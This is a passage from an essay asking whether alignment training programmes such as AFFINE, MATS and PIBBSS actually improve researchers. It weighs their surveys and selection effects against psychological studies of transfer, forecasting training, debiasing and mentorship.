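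They therefore ruled out new research. According to their call for applicants, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, participants would study a topic, think about it, discuss it and then teach it to someone else, usually one to one. The organisers built an app where people could offer to explain a topic and others could request a session. Nineteen mentors also gave talks, workshops or individual advice, some for only part of the month. One was Linda Linsefors, who had taken part in Refine. The organisers didn't want participants to depend on mentors, partly because good ones are scarce and partly because they hoped participants would learn to take the initiative. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, posted on the funding website Manifund, they had requested at least $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty participants.

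In *AFFINE: A Retrospective* (2026), the organisers say that their main difficulty was getting participants to believe them. Participants assumed that someone was secretly judging their output and tried to produce whatever that person wanted. Halfway through, the organisers held a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, which one participant had never seen at any other event. They found it worked best to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theoretical work and were asking people only to look in the right kind of direction.

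The organisers would have liked to measure how far they had freed participants to think without worrying about results, but they write, "We can't measure that". They believe they succeeded in the end, and as a sign of this they mention how many whiteboards people filled when they might have been reading or writing papers. They also report some survey results, after warning that the numbers don't matter. On a scale from one to ten, participants gave 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8.1 for its effect on their mental state and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar.

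The organisers are right not to rely on these ratings. When CFAR asked people whether they were glad they had come to its main workshops, they typically answered nine or ten out of ten, and everyone at Refine recommended the programme even though its founder scored it at zero. People who choose to spend weeks with others who share their interests nearly always enjoy it. The figure for long-term productivity was also mostly a prediction, since participants gave it so soon after the seminar.

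The organisers could still find out whether the seminar changed what people work on by checking, a year later, how many participants are studying the foundational questions that AFFINE exists to promote, and comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. They plan another seminar, possibly before the end of 2026, with a lighter schedule and a curriculum that starts with the hardest problems, and they hope to offer a fellowship for longer periods of thinking. Several participants in this seminar wanted to work in governance or public communication, which the organisers at first considered a flaw in the selection. Those participants later said that the seminar had helped them more than events designed for people in governance, so the organisers now intend to invite some people with these interests on purpose.

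### Three tests

None of the five attempts passes all three tests of a claim to have taught a thinking skill.

| | Comparison group | Test that differs from the exercises | Follow-up after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR and MIRI fellows | None | Hiring by MIRI | Only a count of the people MIRI hired |
| Wentworth's workshops | None | None | None |
| Refine | None | Whether participants had a new research agenda | None, as Shimi gave his verdict within weeks |
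| Arnold's puzzles | None, though he designed one | His own impression of his work | His own review |
| AFFINE | None | None, as participants rated themselves | A survey after one month |

The summer fellows programme and Refine do best on the second test, because their organisers looked at what people went on to do. Neither result separates the effect of the teaching from other causes. MIRI could have hired the same people just from meeting them, and Shimi's participants might have failed because of how he chose them. Wentworth, Arnold and the AFFINE organisers say openly that they don't know whether their methods work, so the evidence isn't missing because someone hid bad results. With groups this small, even a careful comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

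Arnold's unused design would have met the first two tests together. He proposed having a large group work through several very different kinds of difficult problem, each with clear answers, in random order over a few months. If general skills improve, people who meet a given kind of problem last should do better on it than people who meet it first. Everyone in the group would get the training, and a separate control group would show how much people would have improved anyway. Participants would also predict whether each approach would work, to learn which of their intuitions hold up on unfamiliar problems. To answer aysja, one task would have to start from a muddled topic with no question attached, and judges who did not know how much training each participant had received would rate the questions participants came up with.

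Arnold never ran the study, because it would take a lot of time from many capable people. He also came to think that it would answer the wrong question, since an average result doesn't show whether the training is worth it for a particular person. That is a fair point for someone deciding whether to attend, but a funder asked to pay for thirty places needs to know the average.

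## Do thinking skills taught in one setting carry over to another?

Psychologists have run studies much like the one Arnold planned for his puzzle training, but with schoolchildren, amateur forecasters and business students instead of alignment researchers. They call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related task, such as from driving a car to driving a van, and far transfer when the two tasks are only loosely related. If a puzzle game made people better at alignment research, that would be far transfer. A course built on criticising alignment proposals needs only near transfer, because that exercise is much closer to the research itself.

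### Chess, music and memory exercises

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't play. Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might be more likely to take up chess. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) separately combined the results of experiments that gave children chess lessons, music lessons or exercises to train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. On tests of school subjects and mental abilities, the trained children outscored the others by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

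Most of this benefit disappeared in the better experiments, which gave the comparison group a different new activity (an active control group). If the comparison group simply carries on with normal lessons, the trained children may do better because a new activity excites them or because everyone expects them to improve. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 against children who carried on as usual, but only 0.03 against active control groups. For working memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. The memory exercises did improve children's scores on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls, so the children learned something, but it stayed close to what they had practised.

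Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later pooled 14 such analyses with almost 22,000 participants, this time including adults and video games. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they counted only active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Results also varied between kinds of training no more than chance would predict, which gives little reason to expect that another kind would work better. The effect of music training is still disputed. *Near and far transfer* argues that Sala and Gobet excluded some results from the music groups but kept comparable ones from the control groups, and a reanalysis of their data gave a significant effect.

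An old explanation for these failures is that a skill carries over only as far as the two tasks share elements. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, none of which turn up outside chess. *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks* gives a clear example. Participants practised puzzles and then met others that looked identical but followed different rules. The practice did not help with these, though participants did improve on puzzles that reused the same rules. This is evidence against the idea that puzzle games train a general ability to solve puzzles.

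The chess studies count less clearly against the programmes in the last section. Chess lessons were supposed to improve the mind in general, whereas Arnold asks people to practise specific habits that they could also use at work, such as listing the assumptions behind a plan. But the chess studies do rule out the idea that any kind of mental effort is enough to improve thinking in general.

### Forecasting world events

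In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of the year. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned more than 2,000 volunteers to different conditions, some with training and some without. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the project's first two years.

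The most useful training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start with a comparison class, for example by asking how often leaders in a similar position have lost office within a few months. It also taught them to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters were more accurate in both years, in tournaments that lasted eight to eleven months.

The training was not what helped most. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5. These were the average scores in the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

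| Forecasters | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 |
| Elite teams of the previous year's best 2% | 0.19 |

Training improved the score by 0.03 or 0.04, and having teammates improved it by about twice as much. The elite teams did far better still, but they combined selection with unusually good colleagues, so we can't tell from their score how much each contributed. The lessons in an alignment fellowship might also account for the smallest part of its effect.

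Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the tournament for four years. Forecasters who received less than an hour of training each year scored 10–12% better than untrained ones in the first two years and 6–7% better in the last two. They analysed only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which would distort the comparison if training affected who kept going. This was probably not a serious problem, because trained and untrained people made about the same number of forecasts.

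Untrained forecasters who returned for a second year did no better than untrained newcomers, even though they had spent months seeing their own scores. Forecasters who revised their answers more often were more accurate in most years, but they also had more recent news. Grit did not reliably predict accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Reported use of comparison classes was associated with better forecasts, and reported use of post-mortems with worse ones, presumably because people hold a post-mortem when a forecast has gone badly.

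The questions changed every year and ranged from missile tests to the euro, so people could evidently apply the same rules to new subjects. But the task was always to put a probability on an event with a deadline. This is therefore good evidence that the training would help a researcher predict the results of her own experiments, but much weaker evidence that it would help her choose a research question.

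### Detective games and a racing team

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether people can learn to avoid common errors of judgement. In two experiments, they randomly assigned 547 people recruited in Pittsburgh to play a one-hour computer game or watch a half-hour video. In the first game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tempt them into confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. After each level, they find out how biased their decisions were and do practice problems.

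In the first experiment, the players' overall bias scores fell by 46% immediately and were still 35% lower eight weeks later. For people who watched the video, the reductions were 19% and 20%. The players also improved on kinds of confirmation-bias problems that the game had not taught. The second experiment covered three other biases, and twelve weeks later scores were still 24% lower for the game and 19% lower for the video.

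Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better than those who had played the game at recognising the biases and telling them apart, but the players committed fewer of them. Learning to recognise an error evidently differs from learning to avoid it, which supports the programmes that rely more on exercises than on lectures. The game also lasted twice as long as the video, though, so the extra time may explain part of its advantage.

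Neither experiment had an untrained group. Participants took similar tests three times and knew what the experimenters were looking for, either of which could have improved their scores. Critics of such training have long suspected that people avoid a bias only when something reminds them of it.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tried to remove the reminders. A business school in Paris offered the detective game to its students, who booked sessions over twenty days. Separately, one of their courses included an unannounced exercise about a motor-racing team, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student had to decide whether to race despite the risk of an expensive engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no obvious pattern. Students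 had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that failure was almost certain in weather as cold as that day's.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% made the wrong decision, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played it. The students who had played came up with fewer arguments for racing than those who hadn't, and about as many against it. The effect seemed to last, since students who had played more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played within the previous eleven days.

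This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to teach thinking, because the students had no reason to connect the exercise with the game. But it is rather fragile. The true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points. Students also chose when to play, and keener ones may have booked earlier. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they accounted for grades, and when they compared only students who played within a day of the exercise, though that left just 50 people. Most trained students still chose the wrong answer. The accepted manuscript reports that they were 29% less likely to do so than untrained students, but the publisher's abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which fits the raw numbers.

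Other experiments had similar results. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, high school students learned about causal illusions, such as believing that a remedy works because people often recover after taking it, when just as many would have recovered without it. Six months later, the lesson still had an effect on a task with a different set-up and subject. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, training made people better at judging their own performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the experiment followed them only to the end of the session.

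### Learning to solve problems

Forecasters and business students only had to choose among answers that somebody else had supplied. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician, tried to teach university students to find solutions for themselves. He thought George Pólya's advice was sound but too general to follow. "Try a simpler related problem", for example, covers a dozen techniques, and a student has to learn each one and when to use it.

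Schoenfeld had also noticed that students wasted much of what they knew. In about 60% of the attempts he recorded, they read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it until time ran out. So while his students worked in small groups, he walked around the room and asked them what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. They couldn't answer at first. Once they realised he would keep asking, they began to ask themselves the same questions. By the end of the course, fewer than 20% of their attempts followed the old pattern.

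In a 1982 study, Schoenfeld compared eleven students on an intensive month-long mathematics course with eight who spent the month learning to program. His students improved greatly, even on problems unlike any in the course, while the programmers hardly improved. This is much weaker evidence than the forecasting experiments, because the groups were tiny and students had chosen their own course. But it is one of the few studies to test a habit that alignment programmes teach, which is stopping to ask why the current task matters. Both the course and the tests were in mathematics, so the study shows transfer only within one subject. *Grounding mathematics in an integrated conceptual structure, part I* also found transfer within mathematics. A trigonometry lesson that tied the rules to an underlying concept helped people with problems the lesson had not covered.

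In productive failure, a teaching method developed by Manu Kapur, students attempt a problem before anyone explains how to solve it. For instance, they might get several footballers' scoring records and have to invent a measure of consistency. Most fail to find a good one. The teacher then compares their measures with the standard deviation, and they can see what each part of the formula is for because they have run into the difficulties it solves.

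*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who attempted a problem before having it explained did better than those who had the explanation first, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, so a typical student in the first group would beat about 64% of the second. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* found a larger advantage when teachers followed Kapur's design closely. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) analysed 118 comparisons and found that giving students extra help during their attempts made no significant difference.

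*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes a university course in Zurich where about 60% of students chose to do extra problems before five key lectures each semester. They passed more often than usual, but this figure is less reliable because students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better anyway.

Productive failure is a good reason to let newcomers try an alignment problem before they read what others have tried, as Wentworth's exercises do. A mentor can then show them the known obstacles. But these studies measured how well students learned an idea that a teacher then explained. They did not measure whether failing made students better at unsolved problems, where no one can explain the answer afterward to help them learn from the failure.

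### Practice and trustworthy intuition

Many people who design such exercises appeal to deliberate practice, which means repeated work on a specific weakness, with prompt feedback and rising difficulty. A pianist does this when she repeats the four bars she gets wrong, slowly and then faster, but not when she plays the whole piece for pleasure. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues made the idea famous in 1993 with a study of violin students in Berlin. By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, compared with 5,300 for the good ones.

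In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of how practice relates to performance. Differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's performance in games, about a fifth in music and in sport, around 4% in education, and 1% or less in professions such as programming or flying aircraft. Practice also mattered more in predictable activities such as running than in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air.

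Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted any kind of practice, including the kind he considered useless, and he calculated considerably higher figures from the studies that met his definition. The number for professions also rests on few studies and rough measures. A low figure doesn't mean that practice is useless, because if everyone in a profession has practised a great deal, the remaining differences between them will mostly have other causes. Still, research is much more like a profession than like chess, so hours of exercises may not help an alignment researcher as much as they help a violinist.

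Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained in 2009 why practice makes some people's intuitions reliable but not others'. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions without seeming to deliberate. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that reliable intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs usually precede the same results, and people must have been able to learn those signs through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or predict distant political events do not. People feel equally sure in either case, so their confidence doesn't show whether their intuitions are reliable. Skill also tends to stay in the setting where people acquired it. Morewedge and colleagues mention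 that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

Some alignment work meets both conditions, prompt feedback and a regular environment. A researcher who debugs training runs finds out within hours whether her hunch was right, and the same symptoms often have the same cause. Her intuitions about how language models behave also get prompt feedback, but the environment is less regular because developers replace the models every few months. Predicting whether a method will still work on a system far more capable than people meets neither condition. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and his critics is about regularity, since he expects the faults of later models to resemble those of today's and his critics don't.

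Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. A respected alignment researcher could be in a similar position. If she calls an approach hopeless and funders believe her, nobody will work on it, and she will take the lack of progress as evidence that she was right.

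Political forecasting barely meets the conditions either, yet 45 minutes of training helped. This is probably because the training gave people a rule, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, that works even for someone with no intuition about the question. Where alignment researchers can't trust their instincts, they may do better to learn such rules than to practise until their instincts feel reliable.

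### What CFAR's surveys can show

CFAR did more than most to follow up with the people it taught. In a study published in 2015, it surveyed workshop participants before they attended and again about a year later. On average, they reported modest improvements, including in life satisfaction. The follow-up was long enough for any initial enthusiasm to fade, but the study had no control group.

Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because people often sign up for a course in self-improvement when things are going badly. Suppose that life satisfaction in one year has a correlation of 0.6 with satisfaction the next, and that applicants are half a standard deviation below average when they apply. With no workshop at all, one would expect them to improve by

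(1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations

simply because bad patches tend to pass. The numbers are invented, but 0.2 is about the size of effect that a good workshop might plausibly have. Participants also get a year older, and someone who has spent thousands of dollars and four days on self-improvement may want to believe that it worked.

The Paris study suggests an inexpensive way to test whether the skills carry over. CFAR, or any programme with more than one intake a year, could assign applicants to spring or autumn by lottery. In summer, both groups would get the same research task, with no mention of the course. Nobody would lose a place, and those still waiting would be the control group. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of productive failure, a programme would need about 120 people in each group. That is far more than AFFINE or Refine admitted, so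 several programmes would have to pool their applicants.

### Which alignment habits come closest

Several habits from earlier sections resemble something that worked in one of these studies, though each differs from it in an important way.

| Alignment habit | Closest skill that people learned | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the results of one's own experiments | Forecasting political events | Political questions had deadlines and agreed answers |
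| Looking for evidence against one's own explanation | Resisting confirmation bias in the racing exercise | The decisive graph was already on the page |
| Asking why the current task matters | Schoenfeld's questions | The problems had known solutions |
| Trying an alignment problem before reading about it | Productive failure | A teacher explained the answer afterwards |

Prediction is the best supported of these skills, because the forecasting experiments were large and randomized and ran for years. Looking for contrary evidence is the second best supported, but it covers only the part of noticing confusion that comes after a researcher suspects something is wrong. The Paris students who compared the two graphs did what the researcher with the lie-detecting probe did when she trained a second probe on the first layer. But she had to think of that comparison herself, and no study here tested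 whether people can learn to do that. Nobody seems to have compared people trained in builder-breaker with people who were not.

Other habits don't closely resemble anything these experiments tested. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether people can learn to clarify a muddled question, return to a hard problem after flinching from it, or tell which problem deserves three years of work. In every study above, the experimenters could score participants because they already knew the right answer or only had to wait a few months for it. For the same reason, none of the studies could test these habits.

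## Do research fellowships make good researchers or find them?

Researchers might still pass on habits that no experiment has tested when they do real work together, such as a newcomer's project with a mentor at MATS. MATS has surveyed its fellows and mentors in enough detail to show why it is hard to separate the effects of teaching from those of selection.

### From application to extension

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer round was to be the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The current round began on 28 September and lasts ten weeks, in Berkeley and London, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

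For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS selects applicants in three stages. Applicants first describe their background and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who want to do experimental research then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. Applicants who get through choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. The mentors often interview them or set further tests, then rank the people they want. A matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

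Some mentors have asked a lot of applicants. For the winter of 2023–24, Neel Nanda asked his to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show him how far they got. He took 30 of them into a month of online training, where they watched him do research live and then worked in pairs on a short project, and he kept ten of the 30 after that.

Fellows meet their mentor at least once a week. In summer 2023, about a quarter of them had complete control over their research direction, about a quarter were given a project or chose one from a list, and the rest were in between. Halfway through, each fellow writes a plan explaining which danger from AI the project addresses and how it would help. At the end, most give a ten-minute talk.

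MATS also employs research managers, who ask each fellow every week how the project is going, what is holding it up and whether she has feedback for her mentor, then pass a summary to the mentor. MATS introduced this because mentors have little time and fellows may hide problems from someone who will help decide whether they can stay on. The curriculum has also taught some thinking skills directly. Besides the builder-breaker method, MATS in 2023 listed "babble and prune", which means producing many ideas freely and then discarding the bad ones.

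Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, which adds a second round of selection. MATS reports that more than 80% of fellows who apply succeed. In earlier cohorts, selection depended on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan and whether an outside funder had agreed to support the work.

### What fellows and mentors reported

In summer 2023, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. It asked fellows how much they had strengthened their technical skills compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer, and the average answer was 7.2, where 10 meant a significant improvement. On a similar scale, they rated their improvement at steering their own research 6.9 and at explaining how it would reduce the danger from AI 5.9. Their ratings of how well they understood other organisations' research rose by 1.75 points out of ten between the start and end of the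 programme. Of those who answered, 61% said at least half the programme's value came from their mentor.

MATS improved its questions for the next round, which had 63 fellows and ran in the winter of 2023–24. Fellows now rated themselves on all four abilities at the beginning and end, and mentors rated them halfway through.

| Ability (scale of 1 to 10) | Average change in fellows' own rating | Mentors' average rating, halfway |
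|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Knowledge of the field | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Linking research to reducing risk | +1.25 | 7.0 |

The question about research taste covered how well a fellow could revise a research plan, notice confusion and abandon an unproductive direction, which are habits discussed in earlier sections. Someone who scores 5 can tell when she is stuck but can't necessarily find a better direction, while someone who scores 8 can usually find one on her own. So a gain of 1.35 would be substantial if it were real.

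But fellows rated themselves, and a beginner may not know what good research taste looks like. Some lowered their ratings over the programme. MATS suggested that they might have discovered how little they had understood before, in which case their scores would understate how much they learned. Mentors rated the fellows only once, so their ratings show that they thought well of them, but not that the fellows had improved.

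Mentors, who had chosen the fellows themselves, also forecast what each fellow could achieve within a year. Of the 56 fellows they assessed, they thought 43 could publish as first author at a top conference, 23 could get an offer from the safety team of an AI company and 9 could found a new research organisation.

By May 2026, MATS had 527 alumni, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. A few months later it had 631 alumni, and 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in these fields. The second percentage includes another year of graduates, so the drop does not necessarily mean that older alumni had left.

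In 2025, MATS also asked alumni what had helped them. According to MATS, 32 people credited greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill came first by only two responses, and the other three could help someone get a job without making her better at research. Answering was also voluntary, and alumni who had done well were probably more likely to be among the 123 who responded.

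### Why good careers don't settle it

MATS could still have reported that 75% of its fellows were working in AI safety even if the fellowship had taught them nothing. In the winter of 2023–24, 429 people applied for 63 places. If 100 of the applicants would have ended up working in the field anyway, MATS could have reached 75% by choosing 47 of them and 16 other people. It would not have needed to be especially good at choosing, and the applicants had already shown their interest by applying.

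Competition has since increased. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 completed applications for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026. The summer 2026 cohort had about 120 places, so roughly one applicant in 18 got in, compared with one in seven in 2023. Later fellows may do better simply because selection was tighter.

MATS is open about relying heavily on selection. It believes a small number of very promising people account for most of its effect, and it would rather turn down a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The first change it planned after summer 2023 was to select more strictly, because it thought some fellows were unlikely to do enough valuable research to justify the mentoring.

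A collection of 31 statistical analyses of application records from MATS (2026) includes several results that bear directly on how well a fellowship can choose among applicants. These results are provisional, because the collection is unsigned, is not on MATS's own website and appears to be machine-written, and its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables.

In one analysis of a coding test, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at applications more broadly, including education and, in two of the three rounds, reviewers' scores for research independence and publications. Together these accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Each calculation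 used several measures and only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of even this modest fit probably came from chance.

The coding test may still be good at excluding people who would have struggled, but MATS has no ratings for the people it turned away. Height does not tell you much about which professional basketball players are best, because short people rarely become professionals. Similarly, 40% of the fellows admitted in the winter of 2023–24 had a perfect score on the coding test, compared with 15% of all applicants who took it.

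A newer test is meant to measure research taste by asking applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top category among those they wanted, compared with 12% of those in the bottom category. Test scores barely correlated with the main application score, so the test may measure something different. These results show only whom mentors wanted, because the fellows had not yet been rated on their work.

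The analyses also cast doubt on the plan in an earlier section to use mentors' ratings of separate qualities to find out which ones predict good research. Mentors tended to give a fellow similar scores for every quality, and a single overall impression explained 60–70% of the variation. Ratings like these would make it hard to tell whether a fellow succeeded because of her taste, her technical skill or being someone her mentor liked working with.

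### Comparing people on either side of the line

A better test would compare the applicants who almost got in with those who only just did. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. The last 60 people to get an offer were probably similar to those on the list. Two years later, someone could find out what both groups were doing and have their best research judged by experts who didn't know who had been a fellow.

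If 75% of the fellows and 55% of those on the list were working in AI safety by then, MATS would need about 90 people in each group, or two rounds' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Each mentor ranks applicants separately, so there is no single cutoff. Some people on the list also get a place later or join another fellowship. One person examined the profiles of 218 MATS alumni and found that about a fifth had done another fellowship at some point. MATS should therefore compare people by whether they initially got an offer, whatever they did next. This would make the fellowship look somewhat less effective than it is, but comparing people by what they chose to do would bring back the selection effect.

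A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. Mentors could fill most places as usual, then name 80 applicants they found hard to separate, and MATS could fill the last 40 places by drawing lots among them. If applications predict later ratings as poorly as the analyses suggest, this would barely lower the quality of the cohort. Neither method would show how much the fellowship helps the strongest applicants, who are well above the cutoff and might need it least or gain the most from a good mentor.

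MATS could learn more about individual parts of the fellowship by varying them. When it introduced research managers, for example, it could have assigned them to a random half of the fellows and compared the research of the two groups. Instead it asked fellows what difference the managers had made. The median answer was ten extra productive hours in ten weeks, but fellows could only guess what would have happened without a manager.

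### What a mentor passes on

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate good mentoring from good selection in ordinary science, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. Famous scientists attract better students, so the researchers looked at people who had studied with a future prizewinner before the prize. They matched these people with students of mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time but never won a prize. Students choosing between two such mentors could not easily have known which one would win.

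The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. They did best if they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor, which suggests they had learned something more general than the mentor's subject.

This is the best evidence that mentors make a difference, but matching can only account for what is in the records. A very perceptive student might have noticed that one of two similar mentors had better ideas. A mentor who has won a prize can also help former students win one by nominating them, without improving their research. These students also worked with their mentors for years, while a fellowship lasts about three months.

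Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called what such students learn tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, but most cyclists can't tell you that they do this, and reading about it won't teach anyone to ride. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that scientists also follow rules they cannot state. By watching and imitating a master, apprentices pick up these rules, including ones the master does not know about.

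In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

If research taste is partly tacit, a fellowship could teach it where a list of habits fails, but only if fellows see their mentors at work. In the winter of 2023–24, the typical fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, or about 20 hours over the ten weeks. About half the fellows in summer 2023 said that their mentor discussed only the broad outline of their project. These fellows could hear their mentor's opinions but had little chance to see how the mentor dealt with a confusing result. Nanda's live research sessions were closer to the kind of apprenticeship Polanyi had in mind.

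Mentors' time is also the hardest thing to increase. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors said another fellow would take time away from their own projects. Research managers can take over some of the planning and encouragement, but if Polanyi was right, they can't replace the mentor unless they are good researchers too. When MATS asked mentors what their research managers could improve, 40% suggested more research experience. MATS has gone from 15 mentors for 60 fellows to 100 mentors for 120, which should allow more contact, though the benefit depends on whether the new mentors have as much to pass on.

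### A fellowship for people who already do research

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for people who have already learned to do research in another field. Its first fellowship, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, economics and philosophy. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk and then twelve weeks on a project, with 14 alignment researchers as mentors.

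The organisers thought that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment before. This is more believable than a similar claim about MATS would be, because an evolutionary biologist who had never heard of alignment was unlikely to start working on it that summer without the fellowship. But the fellowship changed what she researched, and may not have made her better at research. The organisers were also judging their own programme soon after it ended, and they said it was too early to know who would stay in the field.

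The organisers' account of what went wrong is more informative about skill. Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure, so the organisers planned to admit fewer people without graduate-level experience. Not knowing enough about machine learning held back fellows who tried to apply ideas from their own field to current machine learning systems, and the organisers had not managed to teach them enough. Similarly, some participants in John Wentworth's workshops lacked the background to do the thinking exercises.

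PIBBSS produced less written work than its organisers had hoped, partly because academic fellows aimed for formal papers, which take longer than forum posts. The organisers considered running part of a later programme without mentors because there were so few, but they were wary because they thought this would be hard to do well.

### Are habits secondary?

Wentworth is blunter in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thinks people can find ways to approach the core problems if they have enough ability and technical knowledge, which he puts at "roughly 'physics postdoc'" level. At ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, he met people, many of them physicists, who understood the hard parts and immediately saw ways to approach them. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He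 has tried training people himself and now thinks there is no substitute for years of technical study.

If he is right, the advice on flinching mistakes the effect for the cause: people flinch because they can't see a first step. They should then learn more physics and mathematics rather than practising courage.

His evidence doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. People who attend a conference on alignment theory have already chosen to work on hard theoretical problems, so their responses don't show how a typical physicist would react. He also judges for himself who has made progress, in a field where experts disagree about which work is good. And a physics postdoc has been through several rounds of selection, years of study and a long apprenticeship with a supervisor. Her ability to see how to start on a problem may come from any of these, including the habits and tacit knowledge she picked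 up during her training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he writes that reading his list of reasons why alignment is likely to fail cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list unprompted. He says he tried very hard to replace himself as his health declined, and thinks he failed. He also doubts that funders could solve the problem by paying acclaimed geniuses from other fields millions of dollars each. They proved themselves in fields where good results are easy to recognize, and might do much worse in a field without that advantage. The same doubt applies to Wentworth's physicists, although Yudkowsky accepts that very talented young people who are interested and have done the reading have better odds than most.

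Paul Christiano replied that the list mainly collected points people had made before, and that its choice of what matters reflected Yudkowsky's own interests. If he is right, the fact that nobody else wrote it is weak evidence about who could do good research. Yudkowsky's failure to replace himself is stronger evidence, since he spent years writing about how to think and helped found an institute. But the failure of his methods to produce the person he wanted does not show that no method could.

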